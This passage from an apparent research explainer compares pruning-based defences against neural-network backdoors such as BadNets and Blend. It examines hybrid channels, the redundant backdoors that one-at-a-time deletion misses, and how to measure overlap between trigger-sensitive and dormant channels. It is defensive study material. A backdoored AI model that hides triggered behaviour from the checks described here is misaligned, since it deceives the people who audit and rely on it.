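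These differences reflect more than the quality of the rankings. Fine-Pruning had 5% of the training images, adversarial neuron pruning and reconstructive pruning had 1%, and channel-Lipschitz pruning had none. Each method also had its own stopping rule, and only Fine-Pruning retrained the network afterwards. Li, Jiang and Yi found that, with settings tuned for the best performance, every method except Fine-Pruning reduced both BadNets and Blend to below 2%. Fine-Pruning left them at 25% and 76%, even though it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points.

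### The missing measurement of overlap

The best evidence that some backdoor channels are active on clean images comes from deleting channels one at a time. Li, Jiang and Yi did this in networks with six different backdoors and found that deleting some channels weakened the backdoor but also increased the error on clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues later found similar hybrid channels in speech recognition.

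A hybrid should not be strictly dormant, although deleting a silent channel before batch normalisation can turn it on and cause errors on clean images. The plots also do not show how much each backdoor depended on hybrids, or how active the hybrids were. A channel that responds to 2% of clean images could be a hybrid and still come early in the dormancy ranking.

Deleting channels one at a time can also miss a redundant backdoor. Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron as one whose deletion weakens the backdoor by more than a set amount. In the earlier example, any eight of a hundred channels were enough to carry the backdoor, so none of them counts as a backdoor neuron by this definition.

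*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* has the closest published measurement of overlap. It takes the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change (TAC) and calculates what share of them a defence also ranks near the top. Reconstructive pruning was relatively stable among existing methods. Even when only a small percentage of neurons was considered, it found many of those with high TAC in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but few in networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. No study seems to have reported how many high-TAC channels are also dormant on clean data.

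Researchers who have the trigger could run the same images through the network with and without it, then count how many of the channels whose activations change most (the high-TAC channels) are dormant. They would need to compare that share with the share of dormant channels in the whole layer. If 60% of the layer's channels are dormant, about 60% of the high-TAC channels would be dormant by chance, so a 60% overlap would be no evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in dormant channels.
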